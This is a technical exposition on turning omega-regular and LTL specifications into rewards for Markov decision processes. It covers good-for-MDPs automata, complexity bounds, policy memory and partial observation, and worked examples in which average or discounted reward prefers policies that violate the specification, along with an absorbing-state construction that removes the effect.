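So far the automaton has been deterministic, which rules out the simple Büchi condition for some specifications. We can instead form a product with a nondeterministic Büchi automaton by letting the policy choose the automaton's moves along with the system's actions. Every accepting run of this product satisfies the specification, so the product never overestimates the best P(sat), but it can underestimate that value because the right move may depend on letters that come later.

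*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2019) gives an extreme example, an automaton that accepts every word over the letters a and b but must predict each letter before reading it. If a fair coin produces the letters, every word is acceptable and P(sat) = 1. But in the product, the policy has to predict each toss, and one wrong prediction makes the run reject. The policy gets the first n predictions right with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the highest acceptance probability it can achieve is zero.

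Limit-deterministic Büchi automata restrict the nondeterminism by dividing the states into two parts. The second part is deterministic, contains all accepting transitions, and has no transitions back to the first. The automaton for "eventually always a" that jumps to a state where it can read only a has this form. It works in every finite MDP because the policy can wait until the run has entered an end component in which only a occurs, and then jump. The jump remains available while the policy waits.

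*The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) shows how to convert any Büchi automaton into a limit-deterministic one. The new automaton starts in a copy of the original in which no transition is accepting, then jumps to a second part that tracks two sets of states. Q contains all states that the original automaton could have reached since the jump, and P contains those it could have reached by a path with an accepting transition since the last reset. When P and Q become equal, the new automaton takes an accepting transition and resets P.

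If there are infinitely many resets, every state in Q at one reset is reachable from a state in Q at the previous reset by a path that includes an accepting transition. These paths form an infinite tree with finite branching, so the tree has an infinite branch, which is an accepting run of the original automaton. The new automaton has at most exponentially many states.

A limit-deterministic automaton can still be unsuitable for finding such a policy. For example, an automaton that must guess the first letter before reading it, and is deterministic from then on, can accept every word. But if the letters are fair coin tosses, any guess is wrong with probability 1/2, so the best probability of acceptance in the product is only 1/2. The standard constructions avoid this by allowing the jump into the deterministic part at any time.

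Hahn and colleagues therefore define the property we need, calling an automaton good for MDPs if, for every finite MDP, the maximum probability of acceptance in the product equals the maximum P(sat). Deterministic automata have this property, and so do the limit-deterministic automata from the standard constructions. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) describes this property informally as nondeterminism that does not stop the player from maximising the probability of an accepting run.

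Some automata are good for MDPs without being limit-deterministic. Hahn and colleagues construct "slim" automata, which have at most two moves for each letter from any state. In the standard limit-deterministic construction, the number of possible jumps can be exponential in the size of the original automaton. This hardly matters when we know the MDP, because we can work backwards from the accepting end components to find the right jump. But a learning program has to try the jumps out, and it cannot undo a bad one. Hahn and colleagues also show that an automaton is good for MDPs if it accepts the same language as another automaton that is good for MDPs and can match that automaton's moves one by one. Many of the usual methods for shrinking an automaton therefore preserve the property.

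### The cost of a formula

Specifications are often written as LTL formulas, and translating them into automata takes the most computation. A formula of length k can require a Büchi automaton with exponentially many states in k, and making this automaton deterministic or limit-deterministic adds a second exponential. The remaining analysis takes time polynomial in the size of the product of the automaton and the MDP. In *Computing Probability Bounds for Linear Time Formulas over Concurrent Probabilistic Systems*, Baier, Kwiatkowska and Norman (2002) describe the known time complexity of verifying systems with both nondeterministic and probabilistic behavior against linear-time specifications as double exponential in the formula and polynomial in the number of states.

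Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved that double exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case. They considered the problem of deciding whether every policy satisfies a formula with probability one, which is the natural question when an uncontrolled environment makes the choices. The answer is no exactly when some policy gives the negated formula positive probability. They showed that this decision problem is complete for double exponential time, so any problem solvable in double exponential time reduces to it.

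Their proof encodes a game played on a Turing machine tape with 2ᵏ cells. The policy writes down the machine's configurations cell by cell and chooses one player's moves, while the other player's moves are random. Writing down a whole configuration takes exponentially many steps, but the formula can stay short because it checks only one cell per configuration. This cell is chosen at random after the configuration is written, and the formula checks that the policy reproduces it correctly. A new game begins whenever the policy wins, so if the policy keeps writing incorrect cells, a check almost surely detects an error eventually.

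The same construction applies to deciding whether some policy has P(sat) = 1. If the policy's player has a winning strategy, an honest policy can win every game and satisfy the formula with probability one. If not, every policy has P(sat) = 0. Even distinguishing a maximum satisfaction probability of 1 from one of 0 is therefore hard.

Fixing a policy turns the decision process into a Markov chain, which Courcoubetis and Yannakakis give an algorithm for checking in time linear in the size of the chain and exponential in the size of the formula. Finding a policy can therefore be much harder than checking one. They also point out that specifications tend to be short and programs large, so the dependence on program size often matters most.

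### How much memory a policy needs

The deletion algorithm produces a positional policy on the product. Chatterjee and colleagues note that, for reachability and parity conditions, if any policy satisfies the condition almost surely, then a positional one does. A parity condition assigns each state or transition a numerical priority and requires the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often to be even. According to Hahn and colleagues, positional policies are also enough to maximise the probability of satisfying a Rabin condition.

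A positional policy on the product MDP becomes a finite-memory policy on the original MDP, with the automaton's states as its memory states. In a finite MDP with observable states, infinite-memory policies therefore never achieve a higher probability of satisfying the specification than finite-memory policies.

With a Streett condition, a deterministic policy can need memory beyond the state of the product. Suppose a robot stands between two rooms, returns to the middle after each visit, and has to visit both rooms infinitely often. The Streett condition has two pairs, one for each room, and its automaton needs only one state. A deterministic positional policy always picks the same room, so it fails. One bit of memory is enough to alternate between the rooms, and a policy that tosses a coin in the middle also succeeds with probability one. A Büchi automaton for the same task has to record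 which room is due next, so the product already includes that bit.

### Partial observation

In a partially observable MDP, the policy's input is an observation, which several states can share, rather than the state itself. A policy with infinite memory may then satisfy a specification with probability one when no finite-memory policy can.

Suppose a robot operates a pump, and each start uses up the pump's pressure. While the robot waits, the pressure returns with probability 1/2 at each step and then stays until the next start, but the robot can't tell whether it has returned. Starting the pump without pressure causes a fault. The specification is "start the pump infinitely often and cause only finitely many faults".

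If the robot waits k steps before the k-th start, that start causes a fault with probability 1/2ᵏ. The expected total number of faults is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so almost surely there are only finitely many, and P(sat) = 1. No finite-memory policy can achieve this. However long it waits before a start, the pressure may still not have returned, so any recurrent class that contains a start also contains a fault. The policy either stops using the pump or causes infinitely many faults, so P(sat) = 0.

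Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol consider whether some policy satisfies a parity condition almost surely under partial observation. If we allow all policies, this problem is undecidable, even for very restricted parity conditions such as "eventually always a". It becomes decidable for all parity conditions if we allow only finite-memory policies. The problem is then EXPTIME-complete, and a policy may need exponentially many memory states.

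Büchi conditions remain decidable even if we allow all policies. The policy can track the set of states that the process might be in, and there are at most 2ⁿ such sets. We call a set winning if some policy satisfies the condition almost surely from every state in it. In a winning set, the policy picks at random among the actions after which the new set is certain to be winning. From every state in the set, some sequence of these actions has a positive probability of leading to an accepting transition, and the policy has a positive probability of choosing that sequence. Since there are finitely many combinations of state and set, the probability of doing both has a positive minimum, so accepting transitions occur infinitely often with probability one. A deletion algorithm on these sets finds the winning ones in exponential time.

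The pump's specification is not a Büchi condition on the pump's own states. Tracking the set of possible states does not help, because that set is "pressure or no pressure" after one waiting step and remains so after a hundred.

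## What the limit-average reward of a policy measures

Under a finite-memory policy, P(sat) is the probability that the run enters an accepting recurrent class. The limit-average reward J is the average of the per-step rewards in all the recurrent classes, weighted by the probability that the run enters each class.

### Average reward by recurrent class

We again run the chain in step with a deterministic automaton, so that J and P(sat) refer to the same classes. Let C be a recurrent class and u one of its states. Once the run is in C, its visits to u divide it into rounds. Every round starts afresh from u, so the rounds are independent and have the same distribution. Their expected length is finite because the chain has finitely many states. By the law of large numbers, the average reward per step then converges, on almost every run that enters C, to

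g(C) = (expected reward in a round) / (expected length of a round).

The steps before the run enters C don't affect this limit, since there are only finitely many of them. Rewards are bounded, so the expected averages converge to the expected value of the limit. Hence

J(σ) = Σ Pr[the run enters C | σ] · g(C),

where the sum is over all recurrent classes C. Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, give the same formula for policies that look only at the current state. It covers finite-memory policies too, because the states of our chain include the memory. P(sat) is the same sum with g(C) replaced by 1 for accepting classes and 0 for rejecting ones.

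We compute g(C) by averaging the expected one-step rewards of the states in C, weighting each state v by μ(v), the long-run share of time that the run spends in v. These shares add up to 1, and each μ(v) equals the sum, over all states u in C, of μ(u) times the probability of moving from u to v.

For the checkpoint robot, which earns 1 for every step that ends in a state labelled c, the terms are:

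| Policy | Recurrent class | Probability of entering it | Average reward inside | Score in P(sat) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| slow | the ten loop states | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| fast | the absorbing checkpoint | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| fast | the flooded room | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The slow policy has a limit-average reward of J = 0.1 and satisfies the specification with probability 1. The fast policy has J = 0.5 but floods the robot with probability 0.5, so it satisfies the specification with probability only 0.5. Limit-average reward therefore ranks the fast policy higher.

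Rewards outside the recurrent classes have no effect on J. One of Wang and Atia's test models has an action that gives an immediate reward of 10 and then leads to one of two absorbing states, with rewards of −2 and 5 per step. If both states are equally likely, J = 1.5, and it would still be 1.5 if the action's reward were 10,000.

The transition probabilities inside a class affect J. Suppose the slow loop is slippery at the checkpoint, and the robot stays there with probability 0.9 at each step. It then spends an average of 10 steps per round at the checkpoint and 9 elsewhere, so J rises from 0.1 to 10/19, or about 0.53. Slow now also has a higher average reward than fast, although P(sat) has not changed for either policy. If all ten states are equally slippery, J stays at 0.1, because the robot still divides its time evenly among them.

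J changes continuously with the probabilities as long as the support stays the same, but it can jump when the support changes. Wang and Atia describe a state that gives no reward and leads, with probability ε per step, to an absorbing state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In this example, J = 1 for every ε > 0, but J = 0 for ε = 0.

### Two bounds that hold for every policy

The formula for J applies only to finite-memory policies, but for suitable rewards, J and P(sat) satisfy an inequality under any policy. Let Xₙ be the average reward of a run over its first n steps, so that J is the lower limit of E[Xₙ].

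Take a Büchi condition first, with reward 1 on accepting transitions and 0 on all others. A run that violates the specification takes only finitely many accepting transitions, so its Xₙ goes to zero. Since Xₙ always lies between 0 and 1, the contribution of all violating runs to E[Xₙ] goes to zero as well. The satisfying runs contribute at most their probability. Therefore

J(σ) ≤ P(sat).

If J = 1, the policy satisfies the specification almost surely. The argument bounds both the upper and lower limits of E[Xₙ]. It also works for Büchi automata with restricted nondeterminism, because every accepting run of the product satisfies the specification.

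The specification "eventually always a" has the opposite inequality. Let the reward be 1 for each step on which a holds and 0 otherwise. A run violates this specification if it meets "infinitely often not a", which is a Büchi condition. If we paid 1 whenever a fails, the running average would be 1 − Xₙ, and by the first bound the upper limit of its expected value would be at most 1 − P(sat). So the lower limit of E[Xₙ] is at least P(sat), and

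J(σ) ≥ P(sat).

Almost-sure satisfaction of "eventually always a" therefore implies J = 1.

The first bound applies to the checkpoint robot because the automaton takes an accepting transition one step after each arrival at c, and this delay does not change the averages. The bound is exact for the policy fast. For slow, J = 0.1 implies only that P(sat) is at least 0.1, but P(sat) is 1. Almost-sure satisfaction of a Büchi condition therefore does not imply J = 1, even for a positional policy, so the converse of the first implication fails.

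If a policy has finite memory, J is positive whenever P(sat) is. In an accepting class C with n states and smallest transition probability δ, the run takes a given accepting transition within n steps of any state with probability at least δⁿ, so g(C) is at least δⁿ/n. The slow loop has n = 10 and δ = 1, which gives exactly 0.1. With ten states and δ = 1/2, the lower bound is about 0.0001. A small J is therefore little help in telling whether P(sat) is small or the accepting transitions are merely rare.

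The converse of the second implication does hold for finite-memory policies. If J = 1, every class that the run can enter has average reward 1, because no class can have more. The run takes each transition of its class a positive fraction of the time, so a must hold on all of them. The run therefore almost surely satisfies "eventually always a". J must be exactly 1, since a policy under which a fails once every thousand steps has J = 0.999 and P(sat) = 0.

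### Visits that become ever rarer

With infinite memory, a policy can make a run do something infinitely often even though the long-run fraction of time spent on it is zero. For example, the two-room robot, with one room labelled c and the other a, could now follow a policy that puts it in the c room at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and in the a room at all other steps.

In the first million steps it visits c 20 times, and in the first billion 30 times. In general, the number of visits in n steps is at most 1 + log₂ n, so the share of steps spent at c goes to zero. This one policy gives two counterexamples:

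| Specification | Reward | P(sat) | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| infinitely often c | 1 at each c | 1 | 0 |
| eventually always a | 1 at each a | 0 | 1 |

The first row shows that a policy can satisfy a Büchi condition with certainty and earn an average reward of zero. In the second row, J is at its maximum although every run violates the specification, so the converse that held for finite-memory policies does not hold in general.

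The visits can also become rare more slowly than this. Kazemi and colleagues use a similar policy in which the time between visits to the required state grows without limit. If each gap is one step longer than the last, the policy visits the state about 1,400 times in the first million steps, but the long-run share of steps spent there is still zero.

The fair random walk, which has infinitely many states, had the same property. The system here has only two states, but the policy's memory makes the resulting Markov chain infinite.

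### The average of a single run

J is an expected value, and it may be far from the average reward of any run. Under the fast policy J = 0.5, but each run of the robot averages either 0 or 1. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, give the example of a file server that offers each user a connection of 2,000 kB/s with probability 0.2 and 20 kB/s otherwise. The expected speed is 416 kB/s, which is useful to the server's operator. No user gets that speed, though, and a user may care more about the probability of getting at least 1,500 kB/s.

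We can therefore place a requirement on the average of each run instead of on J. For a Büchi condition with reward 1 on accepting transitions, the right requirement is that the run's average be positive. Under a finite-memory policy, a run that enters an accepting class almost surely has a positive average, and a run that enters a rejecting class has average zero. So

Pr[ the run's average is positive | σ ] = P(sat),

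and the average is positive almost surely exactly when the policy satisfies the specification almost surely. Slow passes this test and fast fails it. By contrast, J > 0 means only that some runs, with positive total probability, have a positive average.

For policies with infinite memory, a run with a positive average still satisfies the specification, because it must take infinitely many accepting transitions. But the converse can fail. The policy that visits c at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … produces a run that satisfies the specification and has average zero.

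With a fixed threshold above zero, the objective would again depend on how often a run visits the checkpoint. If we maximise the probability that a run's average is at least 0.5, we again choose fast, which has probability 1/2, over slow, which has probability 0. Slow would meet a threshold of 0.1, but to choose that threshold we need to know how often the loop visits the checkpoint.

*Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) combines the two kinds of requirement by maximising the expected average subject to a minimum probability that the run's own average stays above a threshold. Its algorithms for the corresponding decision problems run in polynomial time in the size of the MDP. If we require the robot's average to be at least 0.1 with probability one, only slow meets the requirement.

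When the averages don't converge, it also matters whether we take the limit before or after the expectation. Recall the robot that stays in its two rooms for 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps in turn and earns 1 per step in the first room. Its running average swings between values near 1/3 and 2/3. Now let it toss a fair coin at the start and swap the roles of the rooms if the coin shows tails. At any time, the averages after heads and after tails add up to 1, apart from a vanishing effect of the starting room, so the expected average converges to 1/2. Yet every run keeps swinging. This gives three different values:

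- The expected lower limit of a run's average is 1/3.
- The limit of the expected average is 1/2, so J = 1/2.
- The expected upper limit of a run's average is 2/3.

Under a finite-memory policy, all of these values coincide.

### Discount factors close to one

Many learning algorithms maximise discounted reward instead of average reward. For a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the discounted reward of a policy σ is

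D(σ, γ) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … | σ ].

A reward counts for less the later it comes. If we multiply D by 1 − γ, the weights add up to 1, so the result is on the same scale as J. We can also rewrite it in terms of the expected averages Aₙ = E[Xₙ]:

(1 − γ) D(σ, γ) = Σ (1 − γ)² n γⁿ⁻¹ Aₙ,

where the sum is over n = 1, 2, 3, …. The weights (1 − γ)² n γⁿ⁻¹ also add up to 1. As γ approaches 1, the weight on any fixed n goes to zero, so almost all of the weight moves to large n. Under a finite-memory policy Aₙ converges to J, and therefore (1 − γ) D(σ, γ) does too. If one such policy has a higher J than another, it also has a higher discounted reward for every γ close enough to 1.

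For the checkpoint robot, suppose the checkpoint is the first state of the slow loop, so slow earns its rewards at steps 1, 11, 21 and so on. Its discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ is then (1 − γ)/(1 − γ¹⁰). For fast, the same product is 0.5 for every γ.

| γ | slow | fast | Higher discounted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.700 | 0.5 | slow |
| 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.5 | fast |
| 0.99 | 0.105 | 0.5 | fast |
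| 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.5 | fast |

The order of the two policies changes at a γ just above 0.5. Below that value, slow, which satisfies the specification, has the higher discounted reward, but only because it is certain to earn the first reward. If the checkpoint were the second state of the loop, fast would have the higher discounted reward for every γ.

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it maximises discounted reward for every discount factor γ above some threshold below 1. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, trace this definition to a 1962 paper by David Blackwell. Such a policy exists in every finite MDP. For each γ, some positional policy is optimal, and there are only finitely many positional policies. The discounted reward of each one solves a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. If two such ratios are not identical, they are equal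 at only finitely many values of γ below 1. Above the largest of these values, taken over all pairs of policies, the ranking no longer changes, so a policy that is optimal for one such γ is optimal for all of them.

A Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises J, because any policy with a higher J would have a higher discounted value once γ was close enough to 1. But a policy that maximises J need not be Blackwell optimal. Boone and Tuynman give an example of two policies that have the same J because both earn 2 per step in the long run, but only the one that collects an extra reward early on is Blackwell optimal. Discounting thus breaks ties in J by how early the rewards come, which has no general connection with P(sat).

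According to *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023), every finite MDP has a discount factor above which all policies that maximise discounted reward are Blackwell optimal. If we know an upper bound below 1 on this factor, we can maximise J by solving a single discounted problem.

No single bound on γ works for all MDPs. Suppose one policy earns 3 more than another at the start, but 0.001 less on every step. The second policy's per-step advantage has a total discounted value of 0.001/(1 − γ), which exceeds 3 only if γ is above about 0.9997. With a difference of 0.0001 per step, γ would have to be above about 0.99997. Kazemi and colleagues note that the required discount factor is hard to estimate because it depends on the environment's unknown dynamics, and that most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1.

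## Examples in which average reward prefers a policy that fails the specification

The checkpoint robot earns more reward per step on the fast route, but only the slow loop satisfies the specification with probability one. We replace the numbers with parameters to see how bad a policy the limit-average reward can favour. The slow loop now has k states, one of which is the checkpoint. The fast route leads to the absorbing checkpoint with probability q and to the flooded room otherwise.

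| Policy | P(sat) | J |
| --- | --- | --- |
| slow | 1 | 1/k |
| fast | q | q |

Fast has the higher J whenever q is greater than 1/k. With k = 10, a success probability of 0.11 is enough, so a policy that floods the robot 89% of the time can have the higher average reward. With a loop of 1,000 steps, fast has the higher average reward even if it fails 99.8% of the time.

A longer loop lowers the rate at which the robot visits the checkpoint, and with it J, but P(sat) stays at 1.

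Under this reward, J ≤ P(sat), so a policy can have a higher average reward than slow only if its P(sat) is above 1/k. Any policy that achieves the highest possible average reward, J*, has P(sat) of at least J*. The example with q = 0.11 shows that P(sat) can equal J*.

Multiplying all rewards by the same constant doesn't help, because both averages grow by the same factor. Giving a reward of k instead of 1 for the checkpoint in the slow loop would raise J to 1 for slow and leave it at q for fast, but we would have to know the loop's length in advance and give different rewards for the same label in different places. Giving the reward in an absorbing state, as described in the next section, removes the effect of the rate without requiring us to know the loop's length.

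### A choice that keeps coming back

Hahn and colleagues give an example of the same reversal in which the agent faces its choice repeatedly. The agent moves between four cells and has to visit green cells infinitely often without ever entering a blue one. Cells 2 and 3 are green, Cell 1 is blue, and Cell 0, where the agent starts, has no colour. In Cell 0 it has two actions:

- Action a leads to Cell 3, from which the agent returns to Cell 0.
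- Action b leads to Cell 2 with probability p and to Cell 1 with probability 1 − p. In Cell 2, the agent can stay forever.

The automaton is the same as the robot's, with green in place of c and blue in place of b. The reward is 1 for each accepting transition and 0 for all others.

An agent that always chooses action a alternates between Cells 0 and 3, so P(sat) = 1 and J = 1/2. If it chooses action b and stays in Cell 2 whenever it gets there, P(sat) and J both equal p. Choosing b therefore gives the higher J whenever p > 1/2, which is the comparison above with k = 2 and q = p. With p = 0.51, choosing b raises J by 0.01 and lowers P(sat) from 1 to 0.51.

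Because the agent keeps returning to Cell 0, it will almost surely pick b eventually if it has even a small fixed probability, such as 0.01, of picking b on each visit. P(sat) therefore drops to p, the same value as if the agent had picked b at the start.

Hahn and colleagues note that the policies that maximise J here also maximise discounted reward when the discount factor γ is large enough. In this MDP, the first possible reward comes at the second step under either action. The discounted reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, is γ/(1 + γ) for always choosing a and pγ for choosing b. So b gives more discounted reward when γ > (1 − p)/p. This threshold is 2/3 for p = 0.6 and 1/9 for p = 0.9.

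In both examples, the agent cannot undo the failure. If it could instead reach an accepting class with probability one from every state of the product, a finite-memory policy that maximised J would satisfy the Büchi condition almost surely. If such a policy had a positive chance of ending in a rejecting class, where the average reward is zero, changing it to leave that class for an accepting one would increase J. Kazemi and colleagues guarantee that their average-reward learning method converges for communicating MDPs, in which the agent can reach every state from every other under some policy. They also restrict the specifications to absolute liveness properties, for which adding any finite prefix to an acceptable word gives another acceptable word.

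### Penalising the flooded room

An obvious repair is to charge the robot a penalty M for every step it spends in the flooded room. The average reward of slow stays at 1/k, while that of fast becomes q − M(1 − q). So J prefers slow exactly when

M > (q − 1/k) / (1 − q).

For k = 10, this gives the following thresholds:

| q | Probability that fast fails | M must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.011 |
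| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 89 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 899 |

The safer the fast route is, the larger the penalty has to be, because the robot incurs it less often. No fixed M is therefore large enough for every MDP. Solving the inequality for the failure probability shows that fast still has the higher J if it fails with probability below (1 − 1/k)/(1 + M). With k = 10 and M = 1,000, this threshold is about one in 1,100.

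If we know the MDP, we can calculate a sufficient penalty, but then we can also find an almost-sure policy directly with the deletion algorithm. A learning agent doesn't know q, so it cannot tell whether a given M is large enough.

A penalty still limits the risk. A policy that ends in the flooded room with probability f has an average reward of at most (1 − f) − Mf. If some policy avoids the room with certainty, its average reward is at least zero, so a policy that maximises J must have f ≤ 1/(1 + M). With M = 1,000, the chance of flooding is below one in a thousand. This may be enough for some applications, but almost-sure satisfaction requires f = 0.

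The penalty also depends on having a state that marks the violation. Suppose the specification is only "visit the checkpoint infinitely often", and the fast route fails by leading to an empty corridor with no exit. The corridor is not forbidden, and the two-state automaton cannot distinguish it from a long gap between checkpoints. If we charge M for every step without a checkpoint, the slow loop has to pay too. The average reward changes from J to

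J − M(1 − J) = (1 + M)J − M,

which ranks all policies in the same order as J, whatever the value of M.

### A certain failure that earns more than a likely success

For "eventually always a", with a reward of 1 for each step on which a holds, J can even prefer a policy that violates the specification on every run. Suppose an agent has two options:

- The loop has 100 states, and a holds in 99 of them. The agent goes round it forever, so J = 0.99 and P(sat) = 0.
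- The gamble leads with probability 0.9 to an absorbing state where a holds, and otherwise to an absorbing state where it does not. Here J and P(sat) are both 0.9.

The loop has the higher J, although only the gamble has any chance of satisfying the specification. We can bring the gap in satisfaction probability as close to 1 as we like. For example, a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.999 has a lower J than a loop with one violation every 2,000 steps, which has J = 0.9995 but P(sat) = 0. Penalties cannot change this ranking. Since a either holds or fails at each step, subtracting M for each failure again replaces J by (1 + M)J − M, which increases with J.

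For "eventually always a", a policy's average reward J is at least P(sat), its probability of satisfying the specification. A policy that satisfies the specification almost surely therefore has J = 1, since no policy can earn more than 1 per step, and the loop could not earn a higher average reward.

Some finite-memory policy always achieves the highest possible J, and with finite memory J = 1 implies almost-sure satisfaction. So for this specification an almost-sure policy exists exactly when the maximum J is 1, and then any finite-memory policy that maximises J satisfies the specification almost surely. If the maximum is below 1, we can infer little about P(sat) from it. A maximum of 0.99 could come from the loop, which always fails, or from a gamble that succeeds 99% of the time.

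For a Büchi condition with a reward of 1 on accepting transitions, however, a policy with P(sat) = 0 has J = 0. It therefore cannot have the highest average reward if some finite-memory policy satisfies the condition with positive probability.

### Rewards based on a Rabin condition

*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) proposes a reward based on a Rabin pair, which consists of a good set and a bad set of states in the product. Each visit to a good state gives a positive reward, which we can set to 1, each visit to a bad state gives −M, and visits to all other states give 0.

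If the condition has several pairs, the method treats each pair as a separate problem and finds a policy that maximises its discounted reward. It then checks each policy's recurrent classes to see whether the policy satisfies the specification almost surely.

Sadigh and colleagues claimed that this method finds an almost-sure policy if one exists. According to their theorem, there is then a pair, with a discount factor γ* and a penalty M*, for which every optimal policy satisfies the specification almost surely whenever γ ≥ γ* and M ≥ M*. The thresholds may depend on the MDP, so the claim does not require a single penalty that works for every MDP.

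In one test, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid had to visit two regions infinitely often and avoid a third. Except at the walls, each action moved the agent in one of two directions, with probability 0.4 each, or left it in place with probability 0.2. The product had 150 states. With rewards of 500 and −500 and a discount factor of 0.98, the method learned a policy that satisfied the specification in 600 trials of 200 steps each.

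Hahn and colleagues showed that the claim is nevertheless false. They restated it for average reward, since Blackwell-optimal policies also maximise J, and gave two counterexamples. One is the MDP with green and blue cells, and the other uses a condition with two Rabin pairs.

### Two goals and two Rabin pairs

In the second example, an agent moves on a 2 × 2 grid. In every cell it can rest, which leaves it where it is, or go, which moves it to the other cell in the same row with probability p and to the other cell in the same column with probability 1 − p, where 0 < p < 1. The cell in the same row as the start has the label g₀, the cell in the same column as the start has the label g₁, and the cell diagonally opposite has the label b. The specification is

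[(F G g₀) ∨ (F G g₁)] ∧ G ¬b,

so the agent has to settle in one of the two goal cells and never enter b. It can do this with certainty by going once and then resting wherever it arrives.

The automaton has one Rabin pair for each goal. For the g₀ pair, g₀ is good and everything else is bad until the agent enters b. The g₁ pair has the corresponding sets for g₁. After the agent has entered b, the automaton stays in a trap whose transitions are neither good nor bad for either pair. The rewards per step are therefore:

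| Where the agent is | Reward from the g₀ pair | Reward from the g₁ pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| start | −M | −M |
| cell with g₀ | 1 | −M |
| cell with g₁ | −M | 1 |
| cell with b, and anywhere afterwards | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent maximises the average reward from the g₀ pair. If it arrives in the g₁ cell, it could satisfy the specification by staying there, but it would then incur a penalty of M at every step. Leaving gives a higher average reward, because the agent may return to the start and get another chance to reach g₀, and even the trap is better than a permanent penalty.

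Let x be the probability that this agent eventually settles in the g₀ cell. From the start, it gets there directly with probability p. Otherwise it arrives in the g₁ cell, from which it returns to the start with probability 1 − p and enters b with probability p. Hence

x = p + (1 − p)² x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p).

Under the reward from the g₁ pair, the equation is y = (1 − p) + p² y, which gives y = 1/(1 + p). For p = 1/2, both policies satisfy the specification with probability 2/3. For p = 0.9, the probability is about 0.53 for this policy and 0.91 for the other. Neither policy ever satisfies the specification with probability 1, although a policy that rests in both goal cells would.

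A larger M only strengthens the agent's incentive to leave the goal cell that the chosen pair doesn't reward. Treating the trap as bad doesn't help either. The penalty for entering the trap would then be the same as for staying in the wrong goal cell, and leaving that cell would still offer a chance of reaching the right one.

Adding the two rewards gives a worse result. Each goal cell then gives 1 − M per step, while the trap gives 0. If M > 1, the agent maximises its average reward by moving until it enters b, so P(sat) = 0.

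The example exposes an error in the proof by Sadigh and colleagues. They assume that if a policy satisfies the specification almost surely, a single Rabin pair accepts all of the policy's recurrent classes. But under the Rabin condition, different runs can satisfy different pairs. Under the policy that rests in both goal cells, runs that end in the g₀ cell satisfy one pair and runs that end in the g₁ cell satisfy the other.

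### Why a single pair is not enough

The MDP with green and blue cells has only one Rabin pair, and its bad set is empty. The penalty therefore never applies, and the risky action b gives a higher J for every p > 1/2.

The proof fails here for another reason. It assumes that an optimal policy has a rejecting class and picks a state s in that class, from which the policy earns at most zero. It then concludes that this policy is not optimal after all, because an almost-sure policy would earn more from s. But an almost-sure policy only has to satisfy the specification from the initial state. If s is the trap, no policy can earn more than zero from there, so there is no contradiction.

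If we put the trap in the automaton's bad set, the agent would receive a reward of −M at each step there, and any M above (p − 1/2)/(1 − p) would make it choose the safe action. The theorem allows the penalty M to depend on the MDP, so this MDP would no longer be a counterexample. The robot that can end up in an empty corridor would still be one, because the two-state automaton for "infinitely often c" has no bad states to penalise.

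The theorem also lets M grow while the discount factor stays fixed, which causes a problem that average reward doesn't have. Suppose the specification is "visit c infinitely often and b only finitely often". An agent can wait in an unlabelled room forever, or pass through b once and then stay at c. The second policy satisfies the specification and has a discounted reward of −M + γ/(1 − γ), while waiting earns zero. With γ = 0.99, waiting is better whenever M > 99. Under average reward, a single penalty has no effect, so the second policy is better for every M.

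The loop and the gamble for "eventually always a" give a counterexample to a conjecture by Sadigh and colleagues. They conjectured that when no policy satisfies the specification almost surely, their method maximises P(sat) if the weights are suitable. This specification needs only one pair, in which a is good and everything else is bad, and as shown above, J is higher for the loop than for the gamble for every M.

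Lowering the discount factor γ does not always help. If the violation comes in the last of the loop's 100 states, it carries at most 1/100 of the total discounted weight for any γ, while with probability 1/10 the gamble violates at every step. The loop therefore has the higher discounted reward for every M and γ, although it satisfies the specification with probability 0 and the gamble does so with probability 0.9.

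*Mungojerrie*, a software tool for testing reward schemes for omega-regular specifications, still includes the method of Sadigh and colleagues. Its documentation warns that the method may give incorrect results and refers to the two counterexamples. Hahn, Perez and colleagues write in *Alternating Good-for-MDPs Automata* that direct translations from Rabin automata to rewards failed, but can be repaired with Büchi automata that are good for MDPs. Such an automaton lets the agent in the 2 × 2 grid wait until it reaches a goal cell before committing to g₀ or g₁. The reward also has to change, because the example with green and blue cells already uses a Büchi automaton.

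## Paying the reward in an absorbing state

The rewards in the last section depended on how often a run takes accepting transitions, but a Büchi condition requires only that it take infinitely many. To remove the effect of frequency, Hahn and colleagues add an absorbing state t to the product and choose a number ζ strictly between 0 and 1. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, it goes to t with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise moves as before. Each step in t gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0.

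A run that reaches t has an average reward of 1, and any other run has an average of 0. J is therefore the probability of reaching t.

With ζ = 0.9, the checkpoint robot has a 10% chance of going to t on each lap of the slow loop. It is still in the loop after k laps with probability 0.9ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows, so J = 1. On the fast route, the robot reaches t with probability 1 if it gets to the absorbing checkpoint, but it can never reach t from the flooded room, so J = 1/2. Both values now equal P(sat), and they stay the same if we lengthen the loop or change ζ.

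A learning program can use this construction without knowing the transition probabilities. It learns in episodes, which are finite trial runs. After each accepting transition, with probability 1 − ζ, it ends the episode and collects the reward.

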